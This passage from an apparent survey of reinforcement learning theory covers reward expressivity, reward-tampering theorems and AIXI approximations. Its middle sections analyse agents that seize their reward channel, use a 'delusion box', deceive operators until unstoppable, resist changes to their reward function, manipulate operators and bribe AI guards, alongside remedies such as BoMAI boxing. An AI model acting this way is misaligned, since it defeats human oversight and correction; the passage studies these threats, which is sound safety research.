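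Another solution is to put the missing information into the state. If the state includes a counter that reads "none", "one" or "more", the reward for the cold store is Markov again. A reward machine is a small device that keeps this kind of record. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who earns 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for platinum, but nothing for doing the steps in the wrong order. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, with a similar device, the agent can achieve the best possible result using a policy that depends only on the expanded state.

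Whether a Markov reward can express a task therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. A counter with three values adds very little to the state. But Abel and colleagues doubted that learners could handle history-based rewards in general, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect assigns probabilities to histories. For example, someone might prefer ten guaranteed deliveries to an even chance of none or eighteen. Bowling and colleagues list five axioms that these preferences must satisfy for a reward to express them. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

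| Axiom | What it demands | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy can't be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A is better than B, B than C, and C than A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Scrapes must stay below a set average |
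| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Any risk of injury is worse than any delay |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step | Enter the cold store exactly once |

If preferences satisfy the first four axioms, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides a score for every history, and the change in that score at each step can serve as a history-based reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

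The cold-store task breaks temporal γ-indifference because the first step reverses the preference. If the robot drove on at its first pass, entering is better at the second, but if it entered at the first pass, driving on is better. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove a preference, but can't reverse it.

The independence axiom rules out some sensible-looking instructions. Suppose the robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging no more than half a scrape per shift. Careful driving delivers 10 parcels with no scrapes, and fast driving delivers 20 with one scrape. Fast driving breaks the limit, so careful driving is better. But choosing between them by coin toss averages 15 parcels and half a scrape, which is within the limit and better than careful driving. Under independence, mixing careful driving with a worse option can never be better than careful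 driving alone, so no reward can express this preference, even one that depends on the whole history.

A strict priority for safety violates continuity. If an injury subtracts as much reward as a million deliveries add, a one-in-a-billion risk of injury subtracts, on average, only a thousandth of the reward for one delivery, so the robot will accept that risk to deliver one more parcel. A larger penalty only lowers the risk the robot will accept. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) analyses this case using a theorem Hausner proved in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, a short list of numbers can represent them. The agent compares the most important number first and looks at the next only to break a tie. For a single outcome that is infinitely bad, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for everything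 else.

This exception matters less in practice than it may seem. If the robot has finitely many policies, there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them, so a large enough penalty ranks them the same way strict priority does. Few people would want strict priority anyway, since it would stop all deliveries to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

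In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied three classes of task common enough to matter to engineers. They required a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy.

For tasks with several objectives, they prove that a Markov reward can express only a fixed weighting of the objectives. Suppose the warehouse has two customers, and three policies deliver these numbers of parcels per day:

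| Policy | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Worse-served customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour customer 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Favour customer 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Share | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, sharing always scores 4, while favouring the customer with the larger weight scores at least 5, so no weighting makes sharing the best policy. Yet someone who cares about the worse-served customer would choose to share. A history-based reward can express this preference by giving the agent the smaller of the two customers' totals at the end of each day.

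But this only works if the goal concerns what happens each day. Skalse and Abate consider a goal that compares averages. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whom to favour, each customer receives 5 parcels on average, which is better than sharing. An agent that maximises an expected value never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, so no reward of any kind can express this goal. If the robot works for many days, the designer can instead reward it for the smaller monthly total, which comes close to the same goal.

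The results on risk are similar. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, but a cautious person might take the 5. Economists often represent caution by applying a function such as the square root to the total. The certain reward then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce this transformed return on every possible trajectory.

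A history-based reward can express the goal of maximizing the square root of a total by giving the increase in that square root at each step. A robot with a total of 0 gets √5 ≈ 2.24 for adding 5, while one with a total of 4 gets only √9 − √4 = 1. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points to related work on goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) handles such goals by adding a "stock" to the state, which acts as a running total.

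Skalse and Abate call their third class modal tasks, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". Suppose a robot with this instruction drives through a fire door. In one warehouse the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The robot's history can be identical in both up to that point, but it has broken the instruction only in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that each environment has a Markov reward for such a task, but no single reward works in every environment, except in trivial cases. To write the right reward for a given warehouse, the designer would have to find out in advance which places the robot can't return from. One reason to want such goals is that a robot trained in simulation to avoid risky situations may cope better when the real world differs slightly from the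 simulation.

### One number or several

Vamplew and colleagues argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should receive a separate number for each objective. They consider a list of numbers more general because a single number is a list of length one. They also point out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises, as in the example of the two customers. Miura (2023) supports them in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* by proving that several Markov rewards together can capture any set of deterministic policies. For the cold store, one reward could give 1 for each entry and another could give −1. A designer could then accept only behaviour that totals at least 1 on the first reward and at least −1 on the second.

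The main reply is that an agent with several reward numbers still has to choose one action, so it needs a rule for trading them off. If the rule satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a single number can represent it, however complicated the trade-offs are. This makes Sutton's remark about the car and the house precise. It also answers part of Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology. They note that the brain may compare different drives on something like a common scale, but that the weights change with context, so food counts for more when an animal is hungry. A single reward can change in the same way if it depends on how hungry the animal is.

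Vamplew and colleagues' argument about learning is better. When the warehouse robot delivers a parcel and scrapes a shelf on the same step, it receives 0.8, and it can't tell from that number that the reward combines +1 and −0.2. If its owner later decides that scrapes matter ten times as much, the robot has to learn the new values from experience. A robot that received the two numbers separately could adapt almost immediately and also explain which trade-off it had made. This is a good reason to give agents more information than a single number, but it doesn't show that a single number can't express the goal.

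### What the theorems imply for AIXI

AIXI's rewards can depend on the whole history, so it avoids failures caused by a lack of memory, such as the cold-store task. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, the designer could score the complete history and give that score as the reward at the last step. Such a reward can express any preferences over complete histories that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The scoring rule also has to be computable, like AIXI's hypotheses.

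Modal tasks are possible too, because the reward comes from the environment and can depend on facts that AIXI hasn't observed. A judge who knows which doors lock can penalise the robot for going through one of those, and AIXI can learn to predict these penalties.

AIXI also needs rewards that stay within fixed limits. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows under some further assumptions that if utility has no limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined for agents of this kind, because short programs can describe enormous numbers. A hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ might predict a utility of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and longer programs can predict so much more that the weighted sum never converges. A designer therefore can't make every parcel worth as much as all the previous ones together, at least if the robot might go on delivering forever.

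The goal "cure this disease" doesn't run into any of these limits. Someone who prefers a cure to no cure, and an earlier cure to a later one, can easily satisfy the four axioms by scoring outcomes between 0 and 1. The theorems therefore don't support the claim that a number can't express this goal.

The theorems also don't show how to write the reward. Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that constructs a Markov reward from preferences, but someone has to answer its questions, including at what odds a gamble is exactly as good as a guaranteed outcome. The number of questions grows with the number of possible observation-action pairs. For a robot with five actions and a black-and-white camera of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of pairs has more than 3,000 digits.

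Some rewards exist but are useless to a designer. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that picks a definite action in each state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. For example, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. To write that reward for "cure this disease", the designer would already have to know how to find the cure. Vamplew and colleagues similarly note that a squirrel can be described as maximising a reward for survival, but this doesn't help anyone write a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

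Recent work mostly takes this difficulty for granted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent has to optimise an approximation. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes one way to build such an approximation, in which the designer lists the features that matter, combines them in a weighted sum, and asks people to compare pairs of trajectories. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. A weighted sum can express more than Skalse and Abate's result might suggest, because a feature can be complicated, such as "entered the cold store exactly once". But the comparisons only narrow down the weights, so the designer has to think of that feature first.

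## Theorems on agents that seize their own reward

Even a reward that expresses a goal perfectly has to reach the agent through the reward channel. An agent that controls this channel can collect the highest possible reward without doing the task. This is reward tampering, the basis of the strongest argument against using reward to give a capable agent a goal.

Hutter warned in his 2005 book on AIXI that agents may manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, as Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Hibbard gives a more drastic example of his own, in which an agent rewarded for helping a person performs brain surgery on them so that they reward it whether or not it helps.

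Hutter was less worried that AIXI would tamper with its own reward circuits. In his 2012 survey, he imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and asked whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He thought it probably would not, because the robot would then die and lose its long-term reward. This argument applies only if tampering makes the agent worse at staying alive.

### When tampering pays

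Suppose the warehouse robot earns an average reward of 0.8 per step by delivering parcels. It could instead spend ten steps rewiring the scanner, earning nothing, and then receive the maximum reward of 1 on every later step. Over H steps, delivering parcels earns 0.8H and tampering earns H − 10, so tampering earns more if H is greater than 50.

| Steps left | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
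| 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 |

Discounting has a similar effect. If the agent lives forever, tampering is better only if γ¹⁰ is above 0.8, meaning γ is above about 0.978. At γ = 0.95, honest work is worth 16 and tampering about 12.

Designers can also raise the reward for honest work. At 0.99 per step, the robot would tamper only with more than 1,000 steps left. People might also notice the tampering and switch the robot off, leaving it with no reward. If tampering succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p(H − 10), which can exceed the 0.8H from honest work only if p is above 80%. A robot that puts its chance of success below 80% therefore keeps delivering parcels, however long its horizon.

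But the threat of being switched off also gives the robot a reason to improve its chances of staying on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that could overwrite the memory location holding its reward. It would still need electricity and spare parts, and its operators might object. It might therefore behave well to deceive them until it controlled enough of its surroundings that nobody could stop it.

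### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines how four agents modelled on AIXI would behave if they could rewrite their own inputs. Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent sends a program to the box and an ordinary action to the world beyond it. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any percept with another. The agent isn't told about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be confident the box exists.

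| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in its percepts | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged from its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it consistently |

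The reward-maximising agent can prefer to use the box without being certain that it works. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a working box, and suppose that, if it has one, honest work would give a reward of 0.8 per step. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most 0.8P + (1 − P), even if the agent would always get the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a working box. Using the box is therefore better if P is above 1/1.2, or about 83%.

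The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If it can fake success in three steps but needs ten to achieve it, it uses the box once P is above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. This agent receives no reward, so it illustrates Mennen's point that removing the reward channel doesn't remove the reason to tamper.

The reward-maximising agent has an advantage over the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents because it has to overwrite only one number, while the other two replace their observations and so blind themselves. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. This weakens Hutter's argument that hacking the reward system would lead to death.

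They then consider an environment that can alter the agent's code. In their simplified case, the only possible alteration turns the agent into a simpleton that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The original agent can get a reward of 1 at every step until its code is altered, and gets 0 afterwards. It therefore maximises reward by protecting its code, and behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because it needs information about threats to stay alive, but looking at the world leads to prediction errors.

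The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because it learns nothing new about the world outside it from a sequence it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be best suited to general intelligence. But nobody could give it the goal "cure this disease". It would study the disease as long as there was something to learn, and it might prefer an outbreak to a cure if the outbreak were more informative.

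Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and some of the results concern agents that already know their environment. The results show what a reward-maximiser does once it is confident that tampering works, but not that AIXI would become confident of this, since AIXI sometimes stops exploring and might never try the delusion box.

### Dewey's value learners

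In "Learning What to Value" (2011), Daniel Dewey argued more broadly that reinforcement learning doesn't suit general intelligence in the real world, because it can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward, and people want other things. In Hibbard's summary of the concern, such agents may alter their environments to increase their rewards whether or not they achieve human goals.

Dewey proposed an agent called a value learner. It starts with a set of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives the probability that each one is right, given any history. It judges a possible future by averaging the utilities these functions assign to it, weighted by their probabilities. The designers don't need to know the right function, but they have to specify what counts as evidence for it.

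Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner wants red or blue boxes on table 3. If the scanner beeps after the robot delivers a red box, that could be evidence for red. But rewiring the scanner moves no boxes, so it has no value under either utility function. If the robot has a sensible rule for what counts as evidence, it has no reason to tamper with the scanner.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues show in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* that an agent that learns its reward function while optimising for it may manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn if its learning rule is badly designed. For example, suppose a robot can move ten red boxes a day or two blue ones, and its owner is equally likely to want either. If the robot asks and then obeys, it moves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 wanted boxes a day on average. If its rule treats whatever the owner says as the correct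 goal, it does better by tricking the owner into saying "red", which gives a score of 10.

The designers can prevent this by having the robot treat the owner's wish as a fact that already exists. An answer the robot gets by a trick then gives it no information about that wish, so red and blue remain equally likely. Moving ten red boxes has an expected value of only 5, so the robot asks honestly. This requires the designers to distinguish honest from corrupted evidence, which is itself a hard problem.

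Dewey was right that maximising reward and achieving a human goal are different aims. But they can still lead to the same behaviour if tampering is impossible or wouldn't increase the agent's reward. His conclusion therefore depends on how often a capable agent can get more reward by tampering.

### Reward from the task or from the signal

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would usually be able to intervene in how its reward is provided. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, starting with a thought experiment in which a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives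 it as its reward. This setup sets aside the problem of choosing the right reward.

The agent has to work out where its reward comes from, and two hypotheses fit its history equally well. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. The agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

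The warehouse robot could run the same kind of test by showing a parcel's label to the scanner without putting the parcel on the table. If it gets a reward, it has learned that the reward depends on the scanner's signal rather than on the delivery.

The argument makes six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
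2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test if the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the signal.
4. Testing that hypothesis is cheap.
5. The agent has a wide enough range of actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest for that control if winning is possible.

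Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival. That conclusion depends on all six assumptions. An agent unable to defeat humanity could still stop doing its task and control its reward channel instead, as long as it could reach the channel.

#### Forming hypotheses about reward

AIXI meets the first assumption by definition, because its mixture includes every computable explanation of its rewards, but a trained neural network might not meet it. Critics object that reward only selects which behaviour survives training, so the trained system need not aim at reward. Experiments have to test whether current models do.

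Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use its early attempts to work out what raises the score. This is a good reply for an agent that keeps learning from reward as it works, but it is less convincing for a system that does only familiar tasks or has stopped receiving reward.

The interviewers also raised the example of evolution, which selected humans for having descendants without making most people care about that explicitly. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and selects only on what has actually happened, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train an agent on situations that haven't happened yet. This is a reason to expect better algorithms to produce agents closer to reward-maximisers, but it doesn't establish how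 close they will get.

#### Deciding whether to run the test

Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It keeps several plausible hypotheses and judges each plan by the one that predicts the worst result. Under the hypothesis that reward follows the parcels, rewiring the scanner earns nothing, so a delivery robot designed this way gives tampering a value of 0 and keeps delivering. It doesn't test the scanner either, since in the worst case the test does nothing but waste time. But this pessimism also makes the robot reject beneficial new plans if a plausible hypothesis predicts that they will go badly.

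The third and fourth assumptions are closely related, because a test that is cheap for one agent may be a poor investment for another. Suppose the warehouse robot gives the signal hypothesis a weight of w, and testing it costs one step's pay of 0.8. If the hypothesis is true, the robot can then rewire the scanner and earn an extra 0.2 per step, minus 10 for the time that takes. With n steps left after the test, testing is worthwhile if

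w × (0.2n − 10) > 0.8

or, equivalently, if n is greater than 50 + 4/w.

| Weight of the signal hypothesis | Steps needed to make testing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than 90 |
| 0.01 | More than 450 |
| 0.001 | More than 4,050 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | More than about 4.2 million |

At one step per second, 4.2 million steps take about seven weeks. An initial bias of a million to one is therefore not enough to stop a robot that plans years ahead.

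If an agent's world is simple, a bias can be large enough to stop it from running the test. Cohen accepts that this would probably be true of a chess program. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning requires only a description of chess, while the signal hypothesis also requires a description of a planet and a computer simulating the game. If that takes 100 extra bits, the program would need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to justify a test. It would also have trouble finding a test made up only of chess moves.

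An agent meant to cure a disease already needs a detailed model of the world, including laboratories, cameras and computers. The signal hypothesis can reuse this model, so it may need only a few extra bits. The bias that protects a chess program is therefore likely to be much weaker in an agent with a high-level goal.

One of the interviewers suggested training the agent with examples in which a person presses a button to cancel the reward whenever something, such as the paper, blocks the camera. Cohen replied that the agent could revise the signal hypothesis to "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button". The examples make the hypothesis slightly longer without refuting it. He was interested in whether many such examples could make it so long that the agent would ignore it.

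A short horizon is a more reliable obstacle. If the robot cares only about its next 50 steps, it has no reason to test the scanner, even if it is certain of what it would find. An agent that no longer receives rewards can't run the test, so it has to act without knowing which hypothesis is true.

#### Gaining control

Rewiring a scanner would not secure a robot's reward for long if people could repair the scanner. Cohen argues that an agent with a long horizon would therefore try to prevent all interference, even from an approaching comet. Reducing its chance of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million would still increase its expected reward. The effort required would not deter the agent unless that effort reduced its reward.

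Whether such control is possible depends heavily on what the agent can do. An agent that can write to people or run programs has many more options than a robot with five actions. One interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Their failure is some evidence that taking over is hard, although none of those groups was much more intelligent than its opponents.

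Adding other AI systems as guards might not help. Cohen argues that if the guards also maximise long-term reward, a more advanced agent could offer all of them the maximum reward forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument assumes that the guards trust the offer, and it doesn't apply to guards that have no long-term stake in their reward.

### Whether AIXI can be directed to any task

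Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) write in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually turns to hijacking its reward. In their account, people can direct a reinforcement learner only as long as solving the task brings it more reward than anything else it could do. The warehouse robot meets this condition when it has fewer than 50 steps left, but not when it has more than 50.

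Their conclusion is stronger than the argument they cite for it from Ring and Orseau. An AIXI with a short horizon, or one that never discovers how to tamper, might keep doing its task. But curing a disease takes years, so an agent rewarded only for the finished cure needs a long horizon. A designer also can't count on a highly capable agent to overlook a way to tamper. The conclusion is therefore most plausible for long tasks in the real world, which include many of the high-level goals people care about.

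Cohen and his co-authors still defend reinforcement learning as a route to general intelligence. They propose an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which works in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. BoMAI tries to maximize only the reward from the current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until that reward has been decided, so power over the outside world is of no use to it.

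Although BoMAI has a short horizon, it learns from all its past episodes. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions, and the more BoMAI expects to learn from this, the more likely it is to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Like AIXI, BoMAI requires far too much computation to build.

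*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), by the same three authors, shows that the agent's model of the world eventually includes the fact that intervening outside the room has no effect on its reward. This result depends on a further formal assumption, which they investigated with experiments.

The room doesn't stop BoMAI from manipulating the operator. Cohen accepts that it might say things that only seem true, but he expects this to damage only the operator's beliefs, so people could still adjust the system and try again. He also warns against relying on a time limit alone, because an agent that cares only about the next hour may still spend an hour and a half breaking the clock that is supposed to end the episode.

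The design also changes the agent's goal. Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI could learn enough about cancer from the operator's data to propose groundbreaking research. BoMAI's reward would depend on whether the proposal convinced the operator, not on whether any patient recovered. People would have to test the proposal outside the room and decide whether to use it.

### Remedies that change where the goal comes from

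Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, group the remedies by whether programmers build in a reward function, a person supplies the reward, or the agent learns a reward function from people as it works. They measure misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the human's over the histories the agent produces. By this measure, a scanner that is an excellent source of reward when the robot can't tamper with it can be a terrible one otherwise.

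If the agent has a built-in reward function, it can simulate each possible future and score it with the function it has now. Everitt and Hutter call this simulation optimisation. Suppose the warehouse robot's function counts delivered parcels. If the robot rewrote the function to return 1 at every step, it would deliver no parcels, so its current function gives that future a score of 0. Delivering parcels scores 0.8 per step, so the robot prefers it at any planning horizon. This remedy requires an agent with an explicit model of the world, and someone still has to write the reward function.

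An agent of this kind may also resist correction. If the owner wants the robot to start delivering letters, the robot can predict that its new reward function will lead it to deliver fewer parcels. That is a loss under its current function, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The designers can instead make it plan as if its function will never change. It then has no reason to resist the owner, but it also has no reason to protect the function from accidental damage.

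A built-in function doesn't prevent the delusion box either, because the robot could show its camera pictures of delivered parcels. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes defining utility by the objects in the agent's learned model of the environment. The robot's model would include both the false pictures and the undelivered parcels, but its utility would depend only on the parcels. Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, such an agent won't modify itself to be deluded. He acknowledges that the agent's concepts may not match the designer's, a weakness Millidge also described.

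AIXI receives its reward from outside, so it has no reward function of its own for scoring simulated futures. Its designers can shorten its horizon, isolate it or guard the reward channel, but otherwise they have to build a different kind of agent.

For agents that learn their reward function from people, Everitt and Hutter suggest decoupled reward data, in which people can provide information about one situation while the agent is in another. An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn the value of having a rewired scanner only by reading the rewired scanner, which gives a reward of 1. With decoupled data, the owner can tell the robot in advance that a rewired scanner is worth nothing. This works only if the robot can't corrupt all its sources of information and people can correctly judge situations they haven't experienced.

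The agent can also change people's judgments by what it does to them. In Hibbard's brain surgery example, the patient may sincerely approve of the agent afterwards. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard addresses this by judging later outcomes by the values people held at an earlier, fixed time, so the agent gains nothing by changing their values later. However, this also ignores changes people make to their values for good reasons, unless someone updates the record.

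## Experiments with computable approximations of AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, so researchers study how such an agent behaves by building computable approximations. Their results matter to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning can lead to general intelligence, because AIXI's theory would be much less important if no practical program could use it.

### Why AIXI can't be computed

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) lists three obstacles to exact computation: there are infinitely many programs, some of them run forever, and their output can be infinitely long. The programs that run forever cause the most trouble. Weighing a program requires knowing whether it will ever print the next percept, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer questions of this kind. Running more programs for longer brings the weights closer to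 the true ones, but nobody can tell how close they are.

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of its programs. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) explains that it picks the output with the highest provable lower bound on future reward. Each extra bit of program length doubles the computation it needs. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen typed characters, but choosing a single action by running every 100-bit program for one nanosecond each would take about 40 trillion years.

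### A program that learns small games

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. They replaced both parts of AIXI's equation, the mixture of all programs and the exhaustive planning. One of the colleagues, David Silver, later co-wrote "Reward is enough".

Their agent replaces the set of all programs with small decision trees that predict the next bit of the history from the most recent ones. For example, a tree might use one set of odds if the last bit was 1, and otherwise look at the bit before it as well. The agent learns the odds by counting. If three 1s and one 0 have followed a certain context of recent bits, it estimates the probability of another 1 as (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. As in the universal prior, each extra bit in a tree's description halves its weight.

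There are 458,330 trees that use at most the previous five bits, and some of the experiments allowed trees to use the previous 96. A method called context tree weighting computes the exact weighted average over all the allowed trees, with work that grows only in proportion to the number of previous bits they can use.

For planning, the agent samples possible futures instead of searching all of them. Each simulation has four stages:

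1. Starting from the present, the agent picks promising actions and draws percepts from its predictor until it reaches a situation that isn't yet in its search tree.
2. It adds that situation to the tree.
3. It continues with random actions up to a fixed horizon.
4. It adds up the reward and updates the average return of every situation along the path.

An action counts as promising if it has earned high returns in earlier simulations or if the agent has rarely tried it. Its score is its average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus C√(ln n / nₐ), where n is the number of visits to the situation, nₐ is the number of times the agent tried the action there, and C sets how much the agent explores. Suppose that in 100 visits the agent has tried "left" 90 times, with an average return of 0.6, and "right" 10 times, with an average return of 0.5. With C = √2, the scores are about 0.92 for "left"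 and 1.46 for "right", so the agent tries "right" in the next simulation.

After a few hundred or a few thousand simulations, the agent takes the action with the best average. In principle it would explore for the same reason as AIXI, because the predictor keeps learning inside each simulation. But the horizons in the experiments were only 2 to 12 steps, and many discoveries take longer than that to produce rewards. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions, which became rarer over time.

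They tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules of any of them. On eight, it came close to the best possible score:

| Task | What the agent had to learn | Steps of experience | Seconds per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | To find one of four cells that all look the same | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | To find cheese while sensing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
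| Tiger | To listen before opening one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | To listen while seated, then stand up and open a door | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | To find a corner without any useful observations | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | To beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | To notice that the opponent repeats a winning rock | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
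| Kuhn poker | To play poker with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report loses 6.5 on average, while opening it after two reports that agree gains about 6.7. A player who listens until the reports favor one door by two averages about 1.08 per step. The agent averaged 1.12 over 5,000 steps, a difference small enough to be chance, so it had learned from rewards and observations that listening was worth the penalty. In Kuhn poker, the agent also reached the best possible average, 1/18 or about 0.056, after 5 million steps, which is a lot of practice for a game with only three cards.

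Veness and colleagues compared the agent with two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. It matched or beat both wherever they could run the comparison. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't handle noughts and crosses, because it has to list every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most tasks but became too slow for long runs. U-Tree had no public version, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own, and another implementation might have done better. They also chose the agent's memory and horizon separately for each task, so some of its apparent generality came from their tuning.

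On most of the tasks, a simpler planner that averaged the results of random continuations after each possible first action did about as well as the sampled search. The main exception was Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner lost 0.97 per step while the full agent gained 3.97. Veness and colleagues suspected that doing well on their tests depended mostly on good prediction and rarely required planning several steps ahead.

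The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent can't see the maze. It senses adjacent walls, the directions of food and ghosts in its line of sight, and whether food is nearby. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. An exhaustive search four steps ahead would cover about 5 × 10²¹ combinations of actions and observations, but the agent used only 500 simulations while it learned. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and more search. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. The four-step horizon may explain the erratic behavior, since every action looks equally bad when there is nothing of interest within four steps.

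Veness and colleagues acknowledged that the agent does badly wherever the last few dozen bits don't predict what comes next, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Controlling a robot in a warehouse would be far beyond its abilities.

### How different ideal agents behave in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared AIXI with several of its theoretical rivals in a small simulated world called AIXIjs. The agent moves around a 10×10 maze, receiving a reward of −1 for each step onto an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 75%, but it looks like any other, so the agent has to find it by standing on it. They ran each agent 50 times, with 600 simulations per action and a horizon of six steps.

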